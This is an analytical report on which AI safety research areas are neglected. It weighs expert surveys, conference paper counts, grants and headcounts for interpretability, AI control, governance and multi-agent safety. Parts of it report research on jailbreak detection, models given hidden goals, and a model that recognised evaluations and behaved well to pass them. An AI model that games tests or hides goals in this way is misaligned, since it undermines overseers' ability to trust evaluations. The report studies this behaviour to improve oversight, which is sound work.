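Interpretability and alignment training are large areas when measured by people or papers, and small only when measured by grants. The headcounts have serious faults, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for interpretability to be as small as control or multi-agent safety. They are also consistent with the paper counts, even though the analysts used different methods. So for these two areas, the grant tally is the least reliable of the three measures.

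Evaluations and governance look much larger by money and people than by counts of conference papers, which leave out the reports that government institutes and non-profits publish. The UK institute has half of the 100 people listed under evaluations. The governance figure of $55 million is a single grant that founded CSET in 2019, so the area's total must be higher.

AI control has few people and papers but receives large grants. The 2025 organisation list shows 10 people at Redwood, so its new funding of about $35 million a year would come to $3.5 million per person, though Redwood may have grown since then. Coefficient Giving says it has encouraged organisations to ask for more money for computing and salaries. A donor could reasonably conclude that Redwood doesn't need another small grant, even if a researcher still sees control as an area with few people.

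AI security could be a large area that the headcounts mostly miss. The organisation list includes 21 people working on AI security, three each at Lakera and Gray Swan, but leaves out Protect AI and HiddenLayer, which together raised $158.5 million. Arb doesn't cover security. However, these companies sell security products, and much of their work may have little to do with the risks that safety funders care about.

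Few people work on agent foundations and few papers cover it, especially since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from research to communications and policy in 2024. But according to the history, past grants to the area were larger than one would expect from its paper count. Multi-agent safety is also small, with between 11 and 25 full-time equivalents and 1% to 2% of conference papers. Both headcounts could easily miss economists and computer scientists who study interacting systems without calling their work AI safety.

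## Where do expert opinion and measured effort disagree, and why?

Expert opinion and measured effort agree on two of the eight areas compared below (multi-agent safety and agent foundations) and clearly disagree on one (governance). For the other five, the measures of effort either conflict with one another or don't exist, so much of the apparent disagreement between experts and data comes from inconsistencies in the data.

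### Eight areas side by side

The expert ratings in the table come from the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which ranked 76 topics. The ratings for seizure of power and governance come from the February 2026 survey of leaders, which is the better source for those two topics. The papers are those in the three-conference count. The money column mixes past grants, new commitments and venture investment, so it gives only a rough idea of how much funding there is.

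| Area | Expert view | Papers (of 2,328) | Money | People (FTE) | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Topics rank from 13th to 60th | 657 | $1.04 million in itemised grants; $200 million in venture investment | At least 100 | Mixed: small only by grants |
| Evaluations | Three of the top five topics | 55, dangerous capabilities only | $96.7 million | At least 100 | Mixed: few papers, large grants |
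| Multi-agent safety | Three of the top 11 topics | 45 | No total | 11–25 | Yes: promising and small, but money data missing |
| AI control | 15th | 9 | $32 million in 2021–23; more than $70 million approved since | 5–50 | Mixed: few papers, large grants |
| Agent foundations | Main topic ranks 59th | 27 | More than its papers would predict | About 8 | Yes: low rating, little current work |
| Model and infrastructure security | Important, but hard to advance with $10 million | No category | $218.5 million in venture investment, purpose unclear | 21 in an incomplete list | Data missing |
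| Seizure of power using AI | Leaders' top choice of risk for more resources | No category | No category | No category | Data missing |
| Governance and advocacy | Leaders' top fields for more resources | 26 | At least $55 million | Part of 489 | No: large, yet leaders want more |

In the 2025 headcount, 489 of the roughly 1,100 people work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. Governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, about three-quarters of what technical safety received that year, according to figures in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. The leaders nevertheless wanted significantly more for advocacy and policy. The 26 conference papers can't be used to judge policy effort, because most policy work appears elsewhere.

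### AI control

Only four specialists rated the control of untrusted models, and they gave it 4.00 out of 5 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. The area has had dedicated funders for years, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. O'Brien and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and staff at the UK institute have endorsed it.

The paper count doesn't match the other measures, evidently because researchers working on control publish mostly outside the three conferences counted. Those conferences accepted nine papers on control in eight years. If Redwood Research's $32 million had funded only those nine, each would have cost more than $3.5 million. A 2025 review of research agendas lists 22 papers on control.

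It is harder to say whether control still needs money. The survey closed in March 2025, and Redwood's new funding is about seven times the $10 million in the survey's question. The same specialists might now think the area is short of people rather than money, as attendees at the 2026 summit broadly believed about the whole field.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations has received more grant money than its number of papers would suggest, the opposite of the pattern in interpretability. The paper count understates the field's output, because keyword searches miss its early papers and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute withheld most of its work. The grants also span many years, and current funding could be much lower than the total suggests because the institute has turned away from research.

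The surveyed specialists don't seem eager to see the area expand. Embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, scored 3.55 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. Eleven people rated it, about twice the average for a topic, so this result is more reliable than the one for control.

The survey's two-year horizon may still have lowered theory's score, because, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, it puts slower research at a disadvantage. Someone who believes that today's methods will fail on much more capable systems could accept a score of 3.09 for the next two years and still call the area neglected. Publication counts can't settle that person's disagreement with the survey respondents, because it is about how AI will develop.

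### Model and infrastructure security

This area covers the protection of model weights, data centres and the supply chain behind them. Specialists rated weight security, including managing encryption keys, 4.50 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. They agreed that it mattered but were close to neutral on whether $10 million would achieve much. Six of the ten topics with the largest gaps between importance and tractability were security topics.

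Work that scores low at $10 million can still have a high return on a larger sum. Suppose a new kind of secure hardware costs $50 million to develop and is useless until it is finished. Five donors with $10 million each would be right to refuse to fund it alone, even if it were the best use of their combined $50 million.

Raters also disagreed strongly on some topics, which the averages don't show. Data centre security had the third-largest spread in ratings of all the topics ranked, with its seven raters divided on both questions. Two other hardware topics were in the top ten for disagreement. A funder should find out why the raters disagreed before committing $50 million.

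Nobody has a good measure of existing security work. The conference counts have no category for it, and security researchers have their own conferences. AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to stop thieves from copying their most valuable product, and they pay for that protection themselves. Security could therefore be important, expensive and already well funded.

### Seizure of power using AI

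The respondent who expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism thought that the same agencies were a more likely source of authoritarian rule. If that is right, the agencies that would usually protect against such a risk have little incentive to work on it, which is better evidence of neglect than the leaders' vote.

There is almost no data on how much work goes into preventing AI from concentrating power. The 2025 survey included the topic, but O'Brien and colleagues dropped it from the ranking because too few people had rated it. They had invited roughly equal numbers of specialists in each category, so the lack of ratings might reflect who chose to answer. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* mentions one specialist organisation, Formation Research, founded to study "lock-in", in which a regime or a set of values becomes permanent. Lawyers and political scientists may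 do related work without calling it AI safety.

The leaders are probably right that the area is small, since a large one would likely have its own category by now. Someone could roughly check this with little effort by searching published conference abstracts and grant databases for terms such as "power concentration", "lock-in" and "coup", reading the results, and asking governance organisations how much staff time they spend on the subject.

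### When authors infer neglect from their own counts

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field puts too much emphasis on attacking AI systems relative to defending them. Zhang sorted by hand the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 further surveys where the ratio could be calculated, it averaged 2.15 but ranged from 0.3 to 5.1.

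These ratios depend heavily on the choice of reviews. Adding up the citations in the first 16 reviews, without removing duplicates, gives 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks, which don't require access to a model's inner workings, lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out instead one review of certified robustness, which seeks mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input won't alter a model's answer, raises it to 1.92.

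The choice of conferences can reverse the result. Attacks outnumber defences by 2.1 to 1 among the cited papers from security conferences, but defences are slightly more common among those from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three conferences in the table above. Someone who counted only papers from those three could conclude that attacks were neglected.

The ratio of papers can also differ from the ratio of effort. As Zhang points out, an attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defence to work against many attackers without making the model less useful. If the average defence paper therefore takes 24% more work than the average attack paper, the 1.24 ratio corresponds to equal effort.

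Zhang doesn't claim that the numbers should be equal, and considers the objection that researchers must understand attacks before they can defend against them. Zhang replies that the gap should have narrowed as the field grew if attacks had dominated only because the threats were new, but it widened. That reply is reasonable for well-studied threats, but incentives provide a better argument for neglect. A new attack is easier to publish than a defence that might fail next year, so researchers may avoid defence even where it would do more good.

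Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, make a similar argument about addiction to AI and deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI. They searched titles and abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, only 10 dealt with threats to cognitive and mental health. They found two on addiction and none on deskilling.

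However, they say that both risks have received considerable attention elsewhere in academia and in the media. Psychologists and education researchers have little reason to publish at machine learning conferences, so the count mainly shows that people who build AI systems seldom study these risks. That could still be a problem, because some proposed remedies, such as assistants that encourage users to stop using them, need developers' help. Deskilling may therefore get too little work from developers even if many other researchers study it.

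Differences in cost make paper counts harder to interpret. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of people interacting with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. The lower figure presumably leaves out salaries. A $1 million budget for such costs could pay for more than 1,000 computational papers or four human studies at $250,000 each, so equal spending on two areas would produce very unequal numbers of papers.

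Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the low count: regulation pushes companies towards other risks, companies profit from heavy use, the harms are hard to detect in a single conversation, researchers prefer problems that yield quick results, and industry influences what academics study. They admit that this list relies heavily on their own perception. The profit motive is the most persuasive of the five, because a company that reduced overuse would lose some business.

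Both papers show that something is rare in the places searched, but only their arguments about incentives suggest neglect in a stronger sense. A low count shows little by itself. Deskilling accounts for ten of 18,000 papers, or about 0.06%, while AI control accounts for nine of the 55,794 accepted at three conferences, or less than 0.02%. Control has the smaller share, yet its best-known organisation has more than $70 million in new funding. The two searches used different methods, but correcting for that would not make paper counts a guide to funding.

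Silva and Oduro also conclude too much from a low count, in their case by treating the 28 papers labelled control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations or biorisk as all of the safety research on catastrophic risk. But a paper on interpretability or scalable oversight may also aim to prevent a catastrophe. Their own definition of safety research includes work on loss of control and misuse, so the count covers only four labels, not all the relevant work.

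### Six causes of disagreement

People may be using different senses of "neglected". The leaders said where additional resources should go, while the headcount measures where people already work, so governance can have many people and still merit more. An organiser could test this explanation by asking leaders to estimate how many people work on governance before asking whether it should grow. Leaders who know the number is large and still want more are making a claim about marginal return, but if they guess far too low and change their answer when they hear the true figure, they were mistaken about the field's size.

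The definition of an area may also differ between sources. O'Brien and colleagues note that AI control overlaps with the monitoring of AI agents, a separate topic that ranked fourth. The conference count also separates the two. Counting its 53 monitoring papers as control would raise the area's total from 9 papers to 62, or 2.7% of all papers. Sorting the same papers by each source's categories would show how much of any disagreement comes from differing definitions.

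Time lags affect both money and opinion. In agent foundations, the grant total includes years of funding for an organisation that has since changed course. New programmes award grants before the resulting papers appear. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, so little of the research by its first 60 grant holders could have reached the 2026 conferences. In the three-conference count, 120 safety papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, and an analyst could measure the delay by matching them to dated grants. If papers regularly follow grants by two or three years, a recent gap between money and papers is no cause for concern. If the papers never appear, the researchers either kept their work private or achieved little.

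Unpublished work is the most likely explanation for gaps in the security row. Zhang cites a review of model extraction (attacks that copy a model) that reports no known industry defences against several of the threats. Companies might have no defences, or they might be keeping them secret. A confidential survey of company security staff could distinguish these cases. Finding many staff despite the small number of papers would point to secrecy, whereas finding few would support the claim of neglect.

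Experts may know mainly the work of their own community. This could have raised the score for seizure of power, since people with one broad outlook were overrepresented at the summit. The same problem may affect judgements about deskilling, because Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers form separate co-author networks. To test this, an organiser could put the same questions to political scientists, ethics researchers and machine learning academics. If only one group thinks an area is neglected, or if each group badly underestimates the work done by the others, the original result mostly reflects who attended the summit.

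Finally, counts don't measure relevance. This matters most for large areas such as interpretability, where a specialist may think that only a fraction of the papers address the problem. It also matters for attack research, because some attacks that reconstruct private training data work best when the system learns from one example at a time, which Zhang contrasts with the broader, more realistic conditions that defences must handle. To test whether relevance explains the disagreement, specialists could read a random sample of papers from each area without seeing who wrote or funded them. If they found a similar fraction relevant in every area, relevance couldn't be the explanation.

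Several of these causes can affect the same row. For AI control, for example, it is unclear which work belongs to the area, conference counts miss work published elsewhere, and experts rated the area before it received its largest grants. It makes sense to check the boundaries between areas first, because an analyst could re-sort the smaller areas in a few days. A confidential survey of companies would take much longer, and the companies might refuse to answer.

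## Did mechanistic interpretability become overcrowded?

Mechanistic interpretability probably became overcrowded only in part. In 2023, interpretability attracted most of the newcomers in a few training programmes, and by early 2025 one technique, the sparse autoencoder, had probably received more effort than its results justified. But there is little evidence that the area as a whole has too many researchers, and since 2025 it has produced tools that helped Anthropic check its models before release.

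### What "overcrowded" could mean

An area may have too many people for the useful projects and mentors available. It may also have falling marginal returns, meaning that each new researcher adds less than the one before. This is normal in a growing field, and another researcher may still be well worth adding. A funder or student mainly needs to know whether interpretability draws researchers away from better areas.

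Mechanistic interpretability could be overcrowded compared with AI control but not compared with evaluations. The 2025 headcounts suggest that interpretability has at least 100 people and control about 11. If returns are logarithmic and the fields are equally tractable, another person would do more good in control unless interpretability is at least nine times as important. Evaluations also have about 100 people, so another person would do as much good in interpretability if the two were equally important. The factor of nine is very rough, since Arb Research's range of 5 to 50 people for control would put it anywhere from 2 to 20.

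Critics of interpretability often argue that it can't do much for safety however many people work on it. This is separate from the claim that the field is overcrowded. If the critics are right, the size of the field hardly matters, because even a small team would be wasting its time.

### The case against interpretability in 2023

Early advocates of mechanistic interpretability wanted more people to work on it. Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published a list of 20 ways the research might reduce risk, though he also warned in a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, that the entire project might be doomed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in July 2025, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. In 2020, Critch had expected interpretability to become less neglected.

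Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) to rebut Nanda's list. Most of the essay is about whether the research can work. Segerie argues that almost anything done with interpretability is probably easier to do without it. For example, Nanda credited interpretability with showing that models can gain abilities suddenly during training. Segerie replies that ordinary behavioural tests had revealed the jump, and that interpretability only found which components appeared at the same time.

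Segerie also thought that detecting deception was out of reach. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability, and only levels seven and eight would help against deceptive models. Segerie judged that the field had reached level two. Even a complete list of the concepts inside a model might not show whether the model is dangerous, because a component that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a harmless model that recognises guns. Segerie added that understanding models better might help companies make them more powerful.

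None of these premises depends on how many people do the research. A separate part of the essay does concern crowding, and its evidence comes from training programmes:

- At the end of ARENA, a technical course in AI safety, 14 of the 16 research projects in June 2023 were on interpretability.
- Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons.
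- Students at three ML4Good bootcamps all began with an interest in interpretability.
- Interpretability streams were among the most competitive at MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers.

Segerie was less confident that interpretability was over-represented among senior researchers. Redwood Research and Conjecture had partly moved away from it, while new teams had formed at Apollo Research, DeepMind and OpenAI.

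The ARENA figure is the most striking, but a course project doesn't commit anyone to a career. The hackathon ratio is also large enough that if Apart ran one interpretability event and one on another subject, about 76% of the participants would be at the interpretability event. But that ratio reflects what people liked to try over a weekend, which may have little to do with where they later worked.

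Competition for places at MATS is evidence of too many applicants, but not of too many researchers, because Nanda takes about eight scholars every six months however many people apply. Segerie says that rejected applicants become disappointed and lose motivation. This would harm AI safety if they gave up on the field, but if they turned to control or evaluations instead, a popular interpretability stream could bring people into less crowded areas.

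Most replies to Segerie were about whether the research could work. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand, so it is a mistake to demand a convincing list of uses first. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* calls the essay well argued but disputes its most general claims. Another critic pointed out that some of Segerie's objections, such as the risk of helping to build more powerful AI, apply to any technique for building aligned models.

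Someone could accept all of these replies and still think that 14 projects out of 16 was too many. Segerie later became more optimistic that interpretability could make progress, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, and largely withdrew the warning that publishing the research was dangerous. But Segerie still wanted researchers to spread out more, and was pleased that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good had broadened their teaching. That change makes the 2023 figures a poor guide to where newcomers go now.

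### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

The technique that had encouraged Segerie soon disappointed one of the leading teams working on it. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated concepts, because overlapping them in this way lets the model represent more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It approximates a list of activations *x* as

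*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d* is a pattern the autoencoder has learned, each *f* is the strength of that pattern in the current text, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes the sum to match *x* closely while keeping nearly every *f* at zero. Researchers hoped that each pattern would correspond to one concept a person could understand.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether this helped with a practical task, detecting users who want something harmful. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, a much simpler method that also reads a model's activations. A linear probe calculates

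score = *w* · *x* + *c*,

and learns the weights *w* and the constant *c* from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards). It then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. The linear probe was almost perfect on both sets. A detector that used a single pattern from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 patterns could, but it did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

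The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues reasoned that the field's large investment made most sense if the technique was going to transform interpretability, in which case it should have been easy to find tasks where it beat simple methods. The technique had failed this test, other groups had found similar problems on related tasks, and the few clear successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings. Smith and colleagues therefore speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in the technique.

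This is the best-supported claim of overcrowding in the dispute, because it rests on a direct comparison between a specific technique and an alternative that needs fewer resources. It is still a judgement about returns, and Smith and colleagues didn't count how many people worked on sparse autoencoders. The test also suited linear probes, because the team knew what it was looking for and had thousands of labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, so they may be more useful for finding problems nobody has thought of. In this project, they helped the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets.

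The result is also weak evidence against interpretability in general, because the winning method uses the model's internals too. DeepMind continued to study model internals, and in December 2025 released a new set of sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use.

### Calls for more investment, and for less

A month after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a much larger interpretability effort in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that developers can't reliably predict or rule out dangerous behaviour in systems they don't understand. He thought recent progress made it likely that within 5 to 10 years they would be able to examine a model the way a doctor examines a brain with a scan. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so interpretability had to speed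 up.

The claims about recent progress are about whether the research can work, which they leave uncertain. Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% or less of the concepts in Sonnet.

The timetable is also a problem. Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035, at least three years after the earliest date for very powerful AI. Amodei hoped that restricting chip exports to China could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use some of that time for interpretability, but this would not close the gap. The case therefore depends on partial progress being useful, which Amodei also believes.

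Amodei said that interpretability gets less attention than the constant stream of new models. That is surely true, but critics could still be right that it gets too much attention compared with other safety research. He urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into it and said the field needed many more academics, some of whom faced cultural resistance from colleagues. An area could easily have too many applicants in safety training programmes and too few researchers in university departments.

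Anthropic had an interest in this argument. Amodei said openly that the company was hiring interpretability researchers, investing in interpretability start-ups and planning to use the research commercially.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argued against the approach in May 2025. It compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. The files that define an advanced model take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out almost everything, including unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

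AI Frontiers then lists techniques that looked promising but later disappointed researchers. For example, saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that some barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model. In 2021, researchers thought they had found what a neuron in a language model responded to, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. In a 2023 study, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model used for one task, but those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

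The article concludes that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should shrink. This is mainly a claim that the research doesn't work. Its only premise about crowding is that interpretability may take resources from more effective research, and the article doesn't measure how much.

The argument about unusual cases is strong against trying to prove a model safe by understanding all of it, but much weaker against more modest uses. For example, a linear probe for harmful requests worked very well in DeepMind's test, even though it doesn't explain the whole model.

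The author prefers representation engineering, which also studies patterns inside a model but starts from high-level concepts such as honesty. The author has worked on that approach, so the article is partly an argument for one kind of interpretability over another. A paper count that grouped both under "interpretability" wouldn't show whether researchers had followed the article's advice.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

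Nanda has said both that interpretability is too popular and that it needs more people. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that he expected it to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with an efficient allocation of people. He thought it drew talent away from better areas because its puzzles were unusually attractive and newcomers could find better teaching materials than in newer areas such as AI control.

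But Nanda also thinks researchers pay too much attention to neglectedness and exaggerate how easily people can switch fields. He believes he would be much less effective elsewhere, because he enjoys the problems and works best with quick feedback. He suggests that people with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected area. That seems sensible, and it means the right number of interpretability researchers depends partly on their interests and strengths.

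Nanda had also lost hope of reaching an almost complete understanding of models. In the full 80,000 Hours interview, he says he once saw a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal". He asks listeners not to conclude that the field should shrink massively. He could therefore accept much of the AI Frontiers critique of full understanding without accepting its recommendation.

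In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts defended the field more broadly. To those who think interpretability is impossible, he replied that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on studying. To those who said the research had led to no improvements, he gave examples, including better model designs that came from work on how models copy patterns.

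Those examples support Potts's case that the research can be useful, but they are mostly improvements in what AI can do. They might also support Segerie's early worry about speeding up AI. On safety, Potts admitted that he still had no success story. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, interpretability had played no part. Potts nevertheless wanted to recruit more of his colleagues and suggested that the field diversify away from safety. A funder who cares only about safety would therefore have less reason than Potts to welcome those recruits.

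Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) turned Nanda's views into advice for the field. The team recommends starting with a problem that matters for safety, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team expects curiosity-driven basic science to be "over-represented relative to its value", because many researchers find it the most appealing, so an additional researcher should probably do more practical work.

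In the post, the DeepMind team also considers whether the attempt to reverse-engineer whole models is overcrowded, and finds this "pretty hard to tell". The closest thing to a check is Arb Research's review, whose entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 FTE, compared with 100 to 200 for reverse engineering. These figures are rough, but they fit DeepMind's impression that most of the field was not working on pragmatic interpretability.

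Ngo objected that researchers who insist on a clear route to impact within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change. Rohin Shah, who also works at DeepMind, answered that most progress is incremental and that incremental work can substantially reduce AI risk. They disagree mainly about what would make AI safe. Someone who thinks safety requires a deep theory of how AI systems work has reason to want more basic interpretability research, even if it has produced few useful tools so far.

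Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also defended the goal of full understanding, citing progress in finding simpler circuits that accurately describe what a model does. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argued that the pragmatic and ambitious camps each had part of the answer.

By 2026 the debate was mostly about which kind of interpretability people should do, rather than how many people should do it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique from that year, argues that judging every method against simple alternatives on practical tasks will favor methods that score well, whether or not they produce understanding. There is no good measure of how common each view is now, and the February 2026 survey of leaders didn't include a separate question about interpretability.

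### What papers, people and ratings show

Interpretability is the largest area in both conference counts, but its share has fallen. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and monitoring together grew about 22-fold, from about 19 papers in 2020 to about 423 in 2025, while all other safety research grew about 57-fold, from about 15 papers to 859. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that interpretability increasingly crowded out other published work, although the 2020 counts are so small that the exact ratios mean little.

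The 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues provides better evidence about the value of more work, because it asked specialists what an extra $10 million would achieve. Its best-rated interpretability topic, "validating and applying interpretability methods", ranked 13th of 76. Its promise score was therefore between those of the sixth-ranked topic (18.6) and AI control, which ranked 15th (17.0). The specialists evidently thought extra money would do about as much good in this kind of interpretability as in control, although the two areas differ in size.

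The lowest-rated interpretability topic ranked 60th, just below embedded agency (part of agent foundations), so it scored at most about 11. The range of scores within interpretability is therefore almost as wide as the gap between control and agent foundations. A funder who treats interpretability as one area will miss most of what the specialists disagreed about.

The survey closed in March 2025, nine months before DeepMind's post, yet the specialists already favoured testing and applying interpretability methods. This makes it less likely that the pragmatic turn was just one team's reaction to a disappointing project. But the specialists who rated interpretability may have favoured their own area.

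An area's popularity alone is weak evidence of its value. A comment on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* suggests that AI companies' research investments often depend on which directions appeal to research leaders and whether good people happen to be available. With the attractive puzzles and good teaching materials that Nanda mentions as well, interpretability would probably have become popular even if it were no more useful than other areas. This makes overcrowding plausible but doesn't establish it, because research can be both enjoyable and worthwhile.

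### Have the returns fallen?

Several results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that interpretability can now help with real safety work. In one of Nanda's favourite examples, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and one with access to a sparse autoencoder won easily. DeepMind later pointed out that the teams had a dataset that included the suspicious documents used to train the model, so some solutions amounted to a clever search through text.

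The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more convincing because the problem was real. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations linked to this awareness and subtracted it while the model was running, and the rate rose to about 8%. There is a small chance that the subtraction itself caused some of the bad behaviour, but DeepMind doubts it.

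This was the kind of success story that Potts had said was missing. It supports extra work on practical interpretability, but not the case for sparse autoencoders, which did no better than a pattern derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. It also doesn't show that the field needs many more people, because the Anthropic team had only five members and could examine a new frontier model before almost anyone else. A hundred more researchers without that access might not have found the problem.

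In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, had taught the company a great deal but still produced complex output. The new technique uses two language models. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

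Anthropic used the technique in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and confirmed the findings with independent methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* also reports an automated test in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than those using the comparison methods, and they could succeed even without the model's training data. Searching that data for suspicious documents therefore can't explain the result, though it might have explained the result of the earlier contest.

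*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that users can't trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the model writing the explanation may invent thoughts that weren't there. This is a serious risk for anyone who relies on the explanations alone. It matters less in an audit like Anthropic's, where investigators treat each explanation as a lead and check it by other means.

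These results count against the claim that interpretability yields almost nothing. AI Frontiers published its article before the Sonnet 4.5 audit and a year before natural language autoencoders, so its record of failures is out of date. The results don't show that returns are rising, because nobody has compared them with the number of researchers involved or with what the same people could have achieved elsewhere.

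### What would show that there are too many researchers?

A high paper count can't do it. Suppose we call a result useful if it beats the best simple method on a safety task. The paper counts below come from the narrow keyword search, but the numbers of useful results are invented:

| Year and case | Papers | Useful results | Extra papers per extra useful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 7 | – |
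| 2025, steady returns | 657 | 66 | 10 |
| 2025, falling returns | 657 | 10 | 196 |

The two 2025 cases have the same paper counts, but an extra paper is about 20 times as productive in the first. With falling returns, the field averages one useful result per 66 papers, while the newest papers produce one per 196, so the average makes the newest work look three times as productive as it is. Even so, an extra paper in another area might be less productive still.

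A funder could learn more about where to spend its next dollar from the weakest projects it supports than from the best. In two or three years, independent reviewers could compare the projects that only just won funding in Schmidt Sciences' 2026 calls on interpretability and multi-agent safety. If the borderline interpretability projects had achieved less per dollar, the next dollar should go to multi-agent safety, however impressive the best interpretability projects were.

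Researchers could also repeat the same practical test every year, such as DeepMind's test for harmful requests or Anthropic's automated audit, and compare the best new interpretability tool with the best simple alternative. If the interpretability tools kept losing while the number of researchers grew, that would be good evidence of low returns. A growing lead for these tools would be encouraging, but investigators would still need to check whether it came from more researchers or from one small team with unusual access.

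MATS could test whether interpretability takes talent from better areas by following applicants who narrowly won or missed a place in an interpretability stream. The two groups should be similar in ability, so comparing their later work would show what difference the place made. If those who missed out moved to control or evaluations and did more useful work there, interpretability would be overcrowded in the most important sense. If they left AI safety, or did worse in other areas, Nanda would be right that people can't easily switch.

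## Is multi-agent and cooperative AI safety neglected?

Research on the safety of interacting AI systems is probably neglected. Few safety papers and few safety researchers deal with the harm that AI agents might cause by interacting with one another, and the handful of specialists who rated the subject in 2025 thought extra money would achieve a lot. Research on interacting agents in general is not neglected, because economists, game theorists and computer scientists have studied them for decades. Whether the safety research counts as neglected therefore depends mostly on how much of this work helps with safety.

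### Two safe systems that cause harm together

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road, A and B, each use an AI system to set prices. Together they get 1,000 customers a day, who all go to the cheaper station, or split evenly if the prices are equal. A station earns €4 per customer at a low price and €6 at a high price. The table shows each station's daily profit, with A's first.

| | B charges low | B charges high |
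|---|---|---|
| **A charges low** | €2,000, €2,000 | €4,000, €0 |
| **A charges high** | €0, €4,000 | €3,000, €3,000 |

If the stations set prices only once, both should charge low, because each earns more that way whatever the other does. But the systems set prices every day and can react to each other. Suppose each has learned to charge high for as long as the other does, and to charge low for ever if the other undercuts it. Undercutting then earns an extra €1,000 on the first day and loses €1,000 on every later day. If a station values a euro tomorrow at *d* euros today, its two options are worth

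staying high = 3,000 ÷ (1 − *d*),

undercutting = 4,000 + 2,000*d* ÷ (1 − *d*).

Keeping prices high is better whenever *d* is above 0.5, as it is for any ordinary business. Customers then pay €2,000 a day more in total.

Each pricing system does what its owner wants, and neither sends the other a message. The harm appears only when both systems adapt, so an evaluator who trained one of them against a rival with a fixed high price would miss it. The system would learn to undercut that rival, which never retaliates.

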